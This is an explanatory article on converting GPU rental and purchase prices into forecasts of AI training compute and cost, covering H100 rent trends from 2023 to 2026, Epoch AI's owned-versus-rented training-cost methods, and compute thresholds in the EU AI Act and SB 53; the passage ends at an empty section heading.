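# How accelerator rental prices and memory capacity enter forecasts of AI compute and its cost

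## From the price of a chip-hour to a forecast of compute

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train AI models and run them for users. Forecasters estimate how much of it the world, or one company, will have in a future year and what it will cost. Few companies publish how much compute they have, but they do publish capital budgets, the size of cloud contracts and hourly chip prices. Forecasters therefore usually start from dollars and convert them into compute. To do this, they need the price of an hour of a chip's time, the amount of arithmetic the chip does in that hour, and an estimate of how both will change.

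### Who owns the chips and who rents them

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation. Most accelerators for rent are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. AMD, a smaller rival, also sells GPUs, and Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Accelerators mostly multiply and add numbers that have a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number a chip does per second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in the same package, holds the model and its working data. A chip with too little HBM, or HBM that it cannot read fast enough, does fewer operations per second than its rated FLOP/s.

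The big owners are the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They use some of their accelerators themselves and rent out the rest. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. When Nvidia reported in August 2026 that its newest racks were running at customers' sites, it named both CoreWeave and Google. AI developers mostly rent. Anthropic uses more than 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which customers can access only through Amazon's cloud, according to gentic.news' *GPU & Accelerator Comparator*. Announcements often leave unclear whether a company will own or rent its chips. In AMD's July 2026 statement *AAI 2026*, Anthropic is to "deploy" up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. "Deploy" could mean either, and gigawatts measure electrical power, not the number of chips.

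Owners and renters pay different prices for the same chip-hour. An owner bears the purchase price, spread over the chip's working life, plus power, space and the cost of capital. A renter pays a rate that has to cover all of this and leave the owner a profit. *MI300X vs H100*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that an hour of Nvidia's H100 costs $1.55 for a neocloud that owns the chip. Customers who signed one-year rental contracts in March 2026 paid around $2.35 an hour.

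Rental comes in three kinds, all quoted per GPU-hour (one accelerator for one hour). Spot rental is cheap, and the provider can interrupt it. On-demand rental runs by the hour at a posted rate. Term rental fixes a price for months or years, and for terms of a year or more the customer typically pays a quarter in advance. (Traders also use "spot" for any price for immediate delivery, whether or not the seller can interrupt the service, so the word in the name of an index may not mean interruptible rental.)

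The $2.35 comes from the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. It is the midpoint of $2.00 to $2.70, the middle half of the one-year contract prices SemiAnalysis found in March 2026. On-demand H100s had sold out. SemiAnalysis' composite index, a weighted average over many providers and kinds of rental, stood at $2.80. The index gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, which may be why it is above the contract range. A forecaster could therefore correctly give the price of an H100 that month as either $2.00 or $2.80, depending on the kind of price used.

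### What an hour of a chip contains

Peak FLOP/s depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. BF16, a common format for training, uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight, and FP4 uses four. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Manufacturers also quote "sparse" peaks, which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros in a fixed pattern. Real models seldom have zeros in this pattern. Nvidia's advertised BF16 peak for the H100, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, is a sparse figure. The dense peak, which counts every number, is half that. The table gives dense BF16 peaks.

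| Chip | Year | HBM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak, dense BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 80 | 2.0 | 312 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2023 | 80 | 3.35 | 989 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 192 | 5.3 | 1,307 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 989 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2025 | 180 | 8 | 2,250 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 268 | 8 | 2,250 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 288 | 8 | 2,516 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 19.2 | 4,000 |
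| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 432 | 23.3 | 5,000 |

Most of these figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, but those for the two 2026 chips come from their makers, Nvidia and AMD. The years for the H100, H200 and B200 come from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* and mark general release, which can be a year after the announcement. Nvidia gives two bandwidth figures for Rubin, 19.2 terabytes per second in the 72-chip rack it now sells and a preliminary 22 terabytes per second for the same GPU in an eight-chip server.

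The H100 and H200 rows have the same peak FLOP/s, so a forecast that counts only FLOP/s treats the two chips as equal, although the H200 has 76% more memory. A forecast for Rubin also depends on the number format, because the chip is 1.6 times as fast as the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's previous racks in BF16 but 3.5 times as fast in FP8. SemiAnalysis attributes this gap to Nvidia's decision to double the width of the chip's matrix units only for FP8 and FP4, in the belief that most work will move away from BF16.

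Forecasters often add up unlike chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. The total depends on the number format in which performance is measured. Nvidia's Ian Buck said on 1 December 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). A thousand racks, with 72 GPUs each, hold 72,000 chips, which equal about 290,000 H100s in BF16 or about 640,000 in FP8.

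AMD's MI455X, sold in a rack named Helios, is at an earlier stage. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors in November that she expected deployments to rise markedly in the fourth quarter, according to the Chinese portal 新浪网's *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026).

### FLOP per dollar

Three identities connect prices to compute. They are true by definition, so any error in a forecast that uses them comes from the numbers a forecaster puts in. For training, the useful one is:

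FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly price

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real job achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for memory, for one another and for repairs, and software can take months to be optimised for a new chip.

If an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, or about 6.1 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 70 million GPU-hours and costs about $165 million. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would finish it in a little over three months.

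Of the three inputs, the price is observed, though only as the middle of a range. The peak is a manufacturer's rating, which is exact once the format is fixed. The 40% utilisation is an assumption, because developers can measure utilisation in their own runs but rarely publish it. This assumption affects the cost more than the spread in prices does. Raising the rent across its whole range, from $2.00 to $2.70, raises the cost of the run from $140 million to $190 million, while lowering utilisation from 50% to 30% raises it from $132 million to $220 million. The easiest mistake to make is in the peak. Someone who copied the sparse figure of 1,979 from Nvidia's specifications would get $82 million, which does not look obviously wrong.

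The $165 million covers only chip rental for one successful training run. It excludes failed attempts, preliminary experiments, data and salaries. It is also based on training entirely in BF16, and a run that did much of its arithmetic in FP8 could cost much less.

### Cost per million tokens

Once a model is in service, its operator cares about output. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and the provider's hardware cost follows from:

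Cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

If the same H100, at $2.35 an hour, produces 1,000 tokens per second, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost to the provider of about $0.65 per million. The price the provider charges customers can move in the opposite direction from this cost.

Here again the price is observed and the output is assumed, but outsiders can at least measure output. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis then divides an hourly rate by the measured output to get a cost per token. The choice of rate makes a large difference. For the H200, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives $1.22 an hour at a hyperscaler, $1.59 at a neocloud and $2.05 at retail, so for the same output, each token costs 68% more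 at the retail rate than at the hyperscaler rate.

Output varies even more. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares chips serving DeepSeek V4 Pro at one target speed and at hyperscalers' July 2026 costs. A million tokens cost $1.41 on the B300 and $5.92 on Nvidia's GB200 rack. The MI355X could not reach the target speed, so no cost per token can be given for it, whatever its rental price. The B300's FP4 peak is only about a third higher than that of a GB200 chip, which is too little to explain a fourfold gap in cost. Tokens per hour also depend on the serving software, how the operator divides the model among chips, and the speed promised to each user.

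Nvidia's claim that Rubin produces tokens at a tenth of the GB200's cost does not belong in a general forecast as it stands, because Nvidia derived it from one model and one request length. Nvidia also labels the performance subject to change. The claim may well hold for that workload, but a forecaster would want to see it tested across many.

### Growth in compute

Forecasts over several years use a third relation:

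Growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Price-performance is computation per dollar, for a stated number format and kind of price. Multiplying the growth factors for spending and price-performance gives the growth factor for compute. If a company doubles its spending in a year and price-performance rises by 36%, it buys 2 × 1.36, or about 2.7, times as much compute.

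Forecasters can observe past spending in company accounts, but they estimate the coming year's spending from budgets that companies announce and then revise. For later years, they normally assume that price-performance will follow a trend. The 36% annual growth rate is one such trend. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, found that peak 16-bit performance per chip grew at that rate. This figure doesn't account for price, so it equals growth in price-performance only if utilisation and the price of a chip-hour stay constant. If rental prices for new chips rose at the same rate, a dollar would buy the same amount of compute as before.

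Price-performance can also fall when the hardware stays the same. The midpoint price for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which cut FLOP per dollar by 28%. A renter who doubled its H100 budget between those months got about 1.45 times the compute. The two factors, spending and price-performance, are also not independent. If many companies double their budgets at once and the factories cannot keep up, some of the new money goes into higher prices.

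### Capability forecasts and compute thresholds

People who forecast AI capabilities rely on these numbers because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. They project the size of the largest training runs and use the cost of a run to work out who could afford one and when.

Legislators have also used training compute to set legal thresholds, because a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. On the H100 figures above, renting chips for that much compute would cost about $16.5 million at the EU threshold and $165 million at California's.

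A fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to cross as price-performance improves. If FLOP per dollar grows by 36% a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $35 million after five years, which far more companies could afford than the threshold's drafters may have had in mind. If utilisation were 30% instead of 40%, the cost would reach $35 million about eleven months later.

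## Epoch AI's training-cost estimates: bought chips against rented chips

The 36% growth rate is the yearly increase in chip speed, regardless of price. Epoch AI has also measured speed per dollar of purchase price, in FLOP/s per dollar. A forecaster needs the chip's working life and utilisation to convert that into FLOP per dollar. If both stay constant, FLOP/s per dollar and FLOP per dollar grow at the same rate.

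### Performance per dollar of purchase price

In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had released between 2006 and 2021. Its researchers merged two older datasets, divided each chip's peak speed by its price and fitted a trend of constant percentage growth. They measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which uses twice as many bits per number as BF16, because far more of the chips had both a price and a 32-bit rating. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year. Smaller groups of chips gave different rates.

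| GPUs in the sample | Number | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 32-bit | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Common in machine-learning research, 32-bit | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month, 32-bit | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| All with a 16-bit rating, 16-bit | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% |

Over five years, growth of 26% a year multiplies performance per dollar by 3.2, and growth of 40% multiplies it by 5.3. The 40% figure may overstate hardware progress. Epoch's researchers suspected that laboratories had spent more over time on the best GPUs. If so, part of the growth came from a change in what the laboratories bought. The researchers settled on a doubling time for performance per dollar of about 2.5 years and thought anything under two years or over three implausible.

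Epoch AI currently estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Using this estimate instead of the 2022 figure raises the computing power per dollar expected after five years by 18%, which is a small difference compared with the others in this section.

The number format can matter much more, as three Nvidia chips show. The P100 of 2016 cost $5,699 and had a 16-bit peak of 19 trillion FLOP/s. The V100 of 2018 cost $11,458 and reached 125 trillion, and the A100 of 2020 cost $15,000 and reached 312 trillion. 16-bit performance per dollar grew by about 60% a year from the P100 to the A100, but by only about 35% a year from the V100 to the A100. The V100 was Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers at once, and introducing them was a one-time gain. A trend line that starts just before such a change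 will project the gain into the future as if it happened every few years. The move to FP8 and then FP4 poses the same problem for anyone fitting a line today.

A dataset of launch prices misses later price changes and the discounts that large buyers negotiate. The A100's price, for example, had fallen to $12,500 by 2022, which raised its performance per dollar by 20%. The dataset also leaves out the server and the network, which roughly double the price of the bare chip by the estimates that Epoch's researchers later used for training clusters. Cluster prices therefore follow the same trend as chip prices only if server and network prices stay in proportion.

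### Two ways to cost a training run

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used purchase prices to estimate what developers had spent on training. They covered models released by the end of 2023 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. They estimated the cost of each final training run twice, once as if the developer owned the chips and once as if it rented them.

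Both calculations start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Some developers had published this figure. For others, the researchers divided the training compute by the speed the chips achieved, as in the calculation of 70 million GPU-hours above.

To estimate the cost of owned chips, Epoch AI took the earliest known price of the GPU, multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiplied again by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. A $15,000 A100, for which the server factor is 1.66 instead of 1.64, comes to about $30,600 installed. Epoch AI then reduced this figure for the chip's age when training began, assuming that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, or 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year, so the A100 is worth about $22,200.

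The run then pays for the value that the chips lose while it is using them:

Amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.32. The formula is a straight-line approximation, close enough for runs of a few months, but the exact loss over a full year is 28%. On this method, the year-old A100 costs about $0.82 an hour and a new one about $1.13.

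The researchers also added the cost of energy. They multiplied the chip-hours by the server's rated power per chip, the share of that power it draws on average (75% for GPUs), an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the industrial price of electricity. On average, energy made up 9% of the total cost, the accelerators 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network 17%.

Costing rented chips takes one multiplication:

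Cloud cost = historical rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

The researchers chose a rental price for each model from a set of 90 prices from 2015 to 2023. They picked the most likely provider, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and the price closest to when the developer would have arranged the chips. By default they used the rate for a three-year commitment, even for developers who had probably committed to less. They had asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that real prices were negotiable and could be far below the posted ones.

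### The results, and how far to trust them

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary Epoch AI published in June 2024, estimates that the cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 with owned chips and 2.6 with rented chips. The estimates for rented chips were about twice as high on average. A revised version of the paper gives a growth factor of 2.5 a year for rented chips, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.1. The interval for owned chips is 2.0 to 2.9.

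The most expensive run in the data was OpenAI's GPT-4, published in March 2023, at $40 million for hardware and energy. The researchers based their projection of billion-dollar runs on growth of 2.4 times a year from that figure, which gives about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. The ends of the growth rate's 90% interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion. The rental method roughly doubles the starting figure, but this brings the billion-dollar date forward by only nine or ten months, the time costs take to double at this rate. The choice between owned and rented prices therefore affects the estimated cost of a single run much more than the forecast year in which runs reach a given cost.

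Estimates for individual models are imprecise. The 90% range for a model trained on GPUs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, which for GPT-4's $40 million means $12 million to $160 million. The researchers could check their results against reported costs for only two models, both fairly small. Meta's engineers recorded $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours of training OPT-175B, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a model from an open research project, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million. The rental method gave $2 million and the ownership method $0.8 million. The rental method was closer for OPT-175B and the ownership method for BLOOM, so these checks don't establish which is better.

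Neither figure measures how much money a would-be competitor would have to raise. Buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, 20 times the amortised figure, because the cluster had most of its value left when the run ended. The figures also leave out failed attempts and experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. They also estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of four models they studied closely.

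### Why the growth rates nearly agree

If rent is always twice the cost of owning, the rented estimate is twice as high in every year and both grow at the same rate. In general:

Growth in rented cost = growth in owned cost × growth in the ratio of rent to ownership cost

If one cost estimate grew 2.6 times a year and the other 2.4 times, the ratio between them rose by about 8% a year. With growth rates of 2.5 and 2.4, it rose by about 4%. At 8% a year, the ratio would nearly double in eight years. But the data are too noisy to distinguish such a rise from no change, and in the revised version the difference between the two growth rates isn't statistically significant.

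Part of the twofold gap comes from the profit a cloud company can be expected to add, along with the cost of chips standing idle between customers. Another part comes from costs that a real owner bears but the ownership method leaves out. The method excludes interest on the money that paid for the chips and the cost of the building. It also charges a training run only for the hours it uses, so if an owner's chips stand idle for a month, the value they lose that month isn't counted in any run's cost.

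The agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because both methods use the same chip-hours. If the researchers had overestimated a model's training compute by a factor of three, both cost estimates would be three times too high and would still agree. The comparison tests the price per chip-hour, and the researchers claimed only that their trend holds up under two ways of estimating that price.

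The price of Google's chips affected the trend more than the choice between owning and renting did. Google has never sold its TPUs, so the researchers had to estimate what each one cost the company. They chose about $5,000, a value between the manufacturing cost of roughly $2,500 and the roughly $10,000 that a comparable GPU would have sold for. Excluding all models trained on TPUs raises growth in the cost of training on owned chips from 2.4 to about 3 times a year.

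The two growth rates would diverge if rents changed while purchase costs did not, and this has since happened. One-year H100 rents rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Over the same five months, the study's depreciation formula lowers the hourly cost of an already-owned H100 by 13%, so the ratio of rent to ownership cost would have risen by 58%. The 2024 study couldn't have shown such a change because it used rental prices that the researchers described as sparse and stable over time.

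Rising rents also cast doubt on the depreciation rate, because a chip that rents for more per hour than it did last year has probably not lost 28% of its value. If it has kept its value, the run has cost its owner less in depreciation than the formula implies, but it has also used hours that the owner could have sold at the higher rent. Economists would count that lost rent as the real cost of the run. On that view, the rental price is the right one even for a developer that owns all its chips, provided it could have found a customer.

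### A run of 10^26 FLOP, owned and rented

Renting H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $165 million at March 2026's one-year contract price and 40% utilisation.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI converts this into a yearly ownership cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the site. Unlike the 2024 study's method, this yearly figure includes the building, land, taxes, staff and the cost of capital. Each $100 spent on servers and networking adds $24 to the yearly cost, while each $100 spent on the building adds $13, because buildings last longer.

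The site in this estimate contains Nvidia's GB200 racks, so its cost doesn't directly apply to H100s. An earlier version of the model, which assumed H100 servers in a site a tenth of the size, gave a cost of $10.8 million per megawatt per year. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so a megawatt powers about 780 H100s, at roughly $1.57 per GPU-hour. That is almost the same as SemiAnalysis' $1.55 for a neocloud, but the agreement is partly luck, since the figure would be $1.75 if switches and storage took a tenth of the power.

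Epoch AI doesn't state how many GB200 GPUs a gigawatt supports. A rack of 72 draws about 130 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would support about 550,000 GPUs if nothing else used power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates by the brokerage Bernstein of $35 billion for a gigawatt and $5.9 million for a rack with its share of the infrastructure. Those figures imply about 5,900 racks, or 427,000 GPUs. Each GPU has a dense BF16 peak of about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the run takes 28 million GPU-hours.

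| Chip and price | Dollars per GPU-hour | GPU-hours (millions) | Cost of the run ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, rented for a year | 2.35 | 70 | 165 |
| H100, owned | 1.57 | 70 | 110 |
| GB200, owned, 427,000 per gigawatt | 2.27 | 28 | 63 |
| GB200, owned, 550,000 per gigawatt | 1.76 | 28 | 49 |

Renting H100s costs 1.5 times as much as owning them here. This gap should be smaller than the twofold gap in the 2024 study because the ownership cost here includes a building and a return on capital. Comparing H100 rents with Epoch's one-gigawatt figure as the cost of owning would give a gap of about threefold, mostly because of the newer chip. The GB200 rows also assume that software achieves as large a share of peak performance on the new racks as on the H100, which may not be true in a rack's first months.

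The ownership cost depends more on the assumed working life of the equipment than on any other input. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. If H100 costs changed in the same proportion, the owned run would cost $169 million with a three-year life, slightly more than renting, and $91 million with a seven-year life. Electricity prices have far less effect. Epoch's inputs imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total, so doubling power prices would add only about $8 million to the cost of the run.

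Estimates of the construction cost also vary. Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt is well below Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion, though Bernstein suggested that Nvidia may have been thinking of later, more expensive racks. Epoch AI earlier used $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware.

### Company spending and the size of training runs in 2026

Frontier developers now seldom publish how many chips they used to train a model or for how long, so outsiders can't repeat the 2024 study on 2026 models. They know more about what each company spends overall. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

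These growth rates cover everything a company does with its chips, including serving customers, so they are not an update of the 2.4. The cost of a single run may grow much more slowly. At $165 million each, one quarter of Anthropic's spending would have paid for 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP. To estimate the cost of a run from company spending, a forecaster has to know what share goes to training and how many runs that share covers. Epoch AI has tried to separate research compute from other compute at three companies, but for Anthropic it had to work from press reports, some of which described the company's own projections.

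A change from renting to owning can also distort the spending trend. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. A company that builds a data centre pays most of the cost before the first chip runs, while a renter pays as it uses the chips. If a forecaster adds construction payments to rent, spending will jump during construction, before the new compute is available. Interest on the debt is also a cost of compute, which the 2024 ownership method would leave out.

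On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid progress in algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said some models had used considerably less.

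The disclosure implies that most of these models each cost less than $165 million to train with rented chips, or $110 million with owned ones, when the compute is priced as H100 time in BF16. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes from McCandlish's comments that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The total excludes earlier experiments. The limit doesn't apply to every model, and Anthropic's largest may well have used more compute.

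An error in estimated training compute carries over to both of the 2024 study's methods, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal it. It can also distort a trend. If estimates were right in 2023, when developers still published more, but double the true values by 2026, true growth of 2.4 times a year would look like 3 times. This particular error doesn't affect the study's own figure of 2.4, because its data end in 2023.

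A training-cost estimate should follow the amount of hardware used rather than the FLOP count, because a chip's speed depends on the number format. In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, revised his figure for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, but now thinks it more likely that Anthropic trained in BF16 with the equivalent of about 25,000. His FLOP count fell by a factor of three or more, but his hardware estimate only halved, because an H100 does BF16 arithmetic at half the speed of FP8.

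The projection of billion-dollar training runs by 2027 is still hard to evaluate. On H100s in BF16, a billion dollars buys about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at the rental price and 9 × 10^26 at the cost of owning. Most of 2026's Claude models used at most a sixth of that compute. But the projection was about only the most expensive publicly announced run, so one very large model from any company would fulfil it. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs costing close to a billion dollars that year.

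McCandlish also drew a conclusion for regulation. Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting threshold for California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 because the higher threshold misses some capable models. A 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $11 million on H100s that the developer owns.

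## The H100's rental price, 2023 to 2026

The $165 million run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would have cost about $119 million at October 2025 rents. Few people in the market expected the increase in rents over the next five months, because they had been falling for two and a half years and Nvidia was delivering a much faster chip in volume.

### Two and a half years of falling rents, then a rise

SemiAnalysis publishes the longest detailed history of H100 rental prices. Its ranges cover the middle half of the prices it found, and the last column gives the midpoint of the one-year range. All prices are in dollars per GPU-hour.

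| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 |
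| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 |

In 2023 chips were scarce, and server makers used the shortage to raise their margins. By 2024 cloud companies had large stocks of H100s, while demand was only beginning to pick up. Neoclouds undercut one another to keep their chips in use before the next generation arrived. The one-year midpoint fell by 44% from the first half of 2023 to October 2025, or about 21% a year. The rise to $2.35 in March 2026 only returned it to its spring 2024 level.

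The contract history ends in April 2026, and later prices come from indexes that measure different things. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports an H100 price of $3.28 an hour on 7 September on Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, up from $2.69 a month earlier. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two prices for mid-October, an average of $2.74 for completed rentals at neoclouds and a median advertised rate of $3.53 across 36 listings. The average for completed rentals had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it was about $2.62 in mid-September, a fifth below Ornn's price the week before.

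EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied H100 price of $2.95 for 28 November. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, also found that GPU rents had risen over the year, although The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the last weeks of November. Most of these autumn prices are above the top of April's contract range, but they are probably for short rentals, which usually cost more per hour than a one-year commitment. They therefore don't show that the contract price has risen since April.

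### Causes of the reversal

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, gives three explanations. One is new demand, above all from agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, so that a single instruction can trigger dozens or hundreds of model calls. SemiAnalysis dates the change to December 2025, when it says agents "began to really work". Annualised revenue at Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code was in heavy demand, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion a quarter later. Image and video generators and freely downloadable models also added to demand.

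AI laboratories kept old chips off the market by extending H100 contracts that were about to end, in some cases at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s to rent, half the providers it asked had none. These renewals were partly a result of the shortage, since laboratories give up old chips more readily when they can get new ones. Renewals can make a shortage worse, but they are unlikely to have started this one.

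The remaining explanation is the price of memory. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. More expensive servers raise the H100's rental price by limiting the supply of new chips that would compete with it, even though they don't change what owners have already paid for their H100s.

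The timing of the rise fits both agents and memory as causes. The one-year midpoint rose by only 4% from October to January, then by 32% from January to March, after agents had improved and just as memory prices soared. The breadth of the rise is more informative than its timing. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rates at neoclouds had risen by 15% to 20% since January for the A100, the H100 and the B200. This suggests a general shortage, because renewals of H100 contracts wouldn't explain a similar rise for the A100 and B200.

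How a forecaster should treat the rise in rents depends on its cause. If demand alone raised rents, a company that buys its own chips avoids most of the increase. If more expensive servers raised them, owning new chips also costs more, and both costing methods in Epoch AI's 2024 study would give higher figures.

### Why SemiAnalysis' composite index hardly moved

Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' one-year midpoint for the H100 rose by 38%, while its composite index for the same chip fell from $2.84 to $2.80.

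To estimate the contract price, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against transactions, including some it arranged itself. The price covers one length of contract, and the parties negotiate it privately. The composite combines this survey with hourly prices from hyperscalers, which have the most weight, and from neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers.

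Posted prices respond slowly to a shortage. A provider of on-demand chips usually keeps the same rate for months, so when demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price changes later, if at all. SemiAnalysis' own on-demand range stayed at $2.20 to $3.00 from October to January, after which no chips were left to rent at the posted rates. SemiAnalysis says the sources it chose for the composite index do change their prices, but the index stayed within four cents of $2.84 over these six months.

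The survey must also have little weight in the composite, unless other prices fell. If its weight were 20%, the rise in contract prices would have added 13 cents to the index, and the other prices would have had to fall by about 21 cents on average for the index to drop by four cents. SemiAnalysis doesn't publish the weights, but a small weight for the survey seems likelier, since Li's neocloud rates were rising in early 2026.

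Over a longer period the two series differ even more. From the second half of 2023 to March 2026, the composite fell by 58%, or 30% a year, and the one-year contract midpoint fell by 21%, or 9% a year. A forecaster using the composite would conclude that a dollar bought 42% more H100 time each year, faster than Epoch AI's 37% trend for new hardware, while one using the contract midpoint would conclude that it bought 10% more. The early composite probably reflects hyperscalers' high list prices, which large customers seldom paid. If so, much of its later decline was list prices falling towards what customers were already paying elsewhere.

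For most forecasts the contract price is the better choice, because customers rent most capacity on contracts of six months or longer. But the largest AI companies get most of their chips through four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of GPUs at a time, at prices that rarely become public. Smaller customers and overflow demand from large ones set the one-year price, so it is sensitive to shortages and somewhat unrepresentative of the market as a whole.

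### The expected fall in Hopper rents

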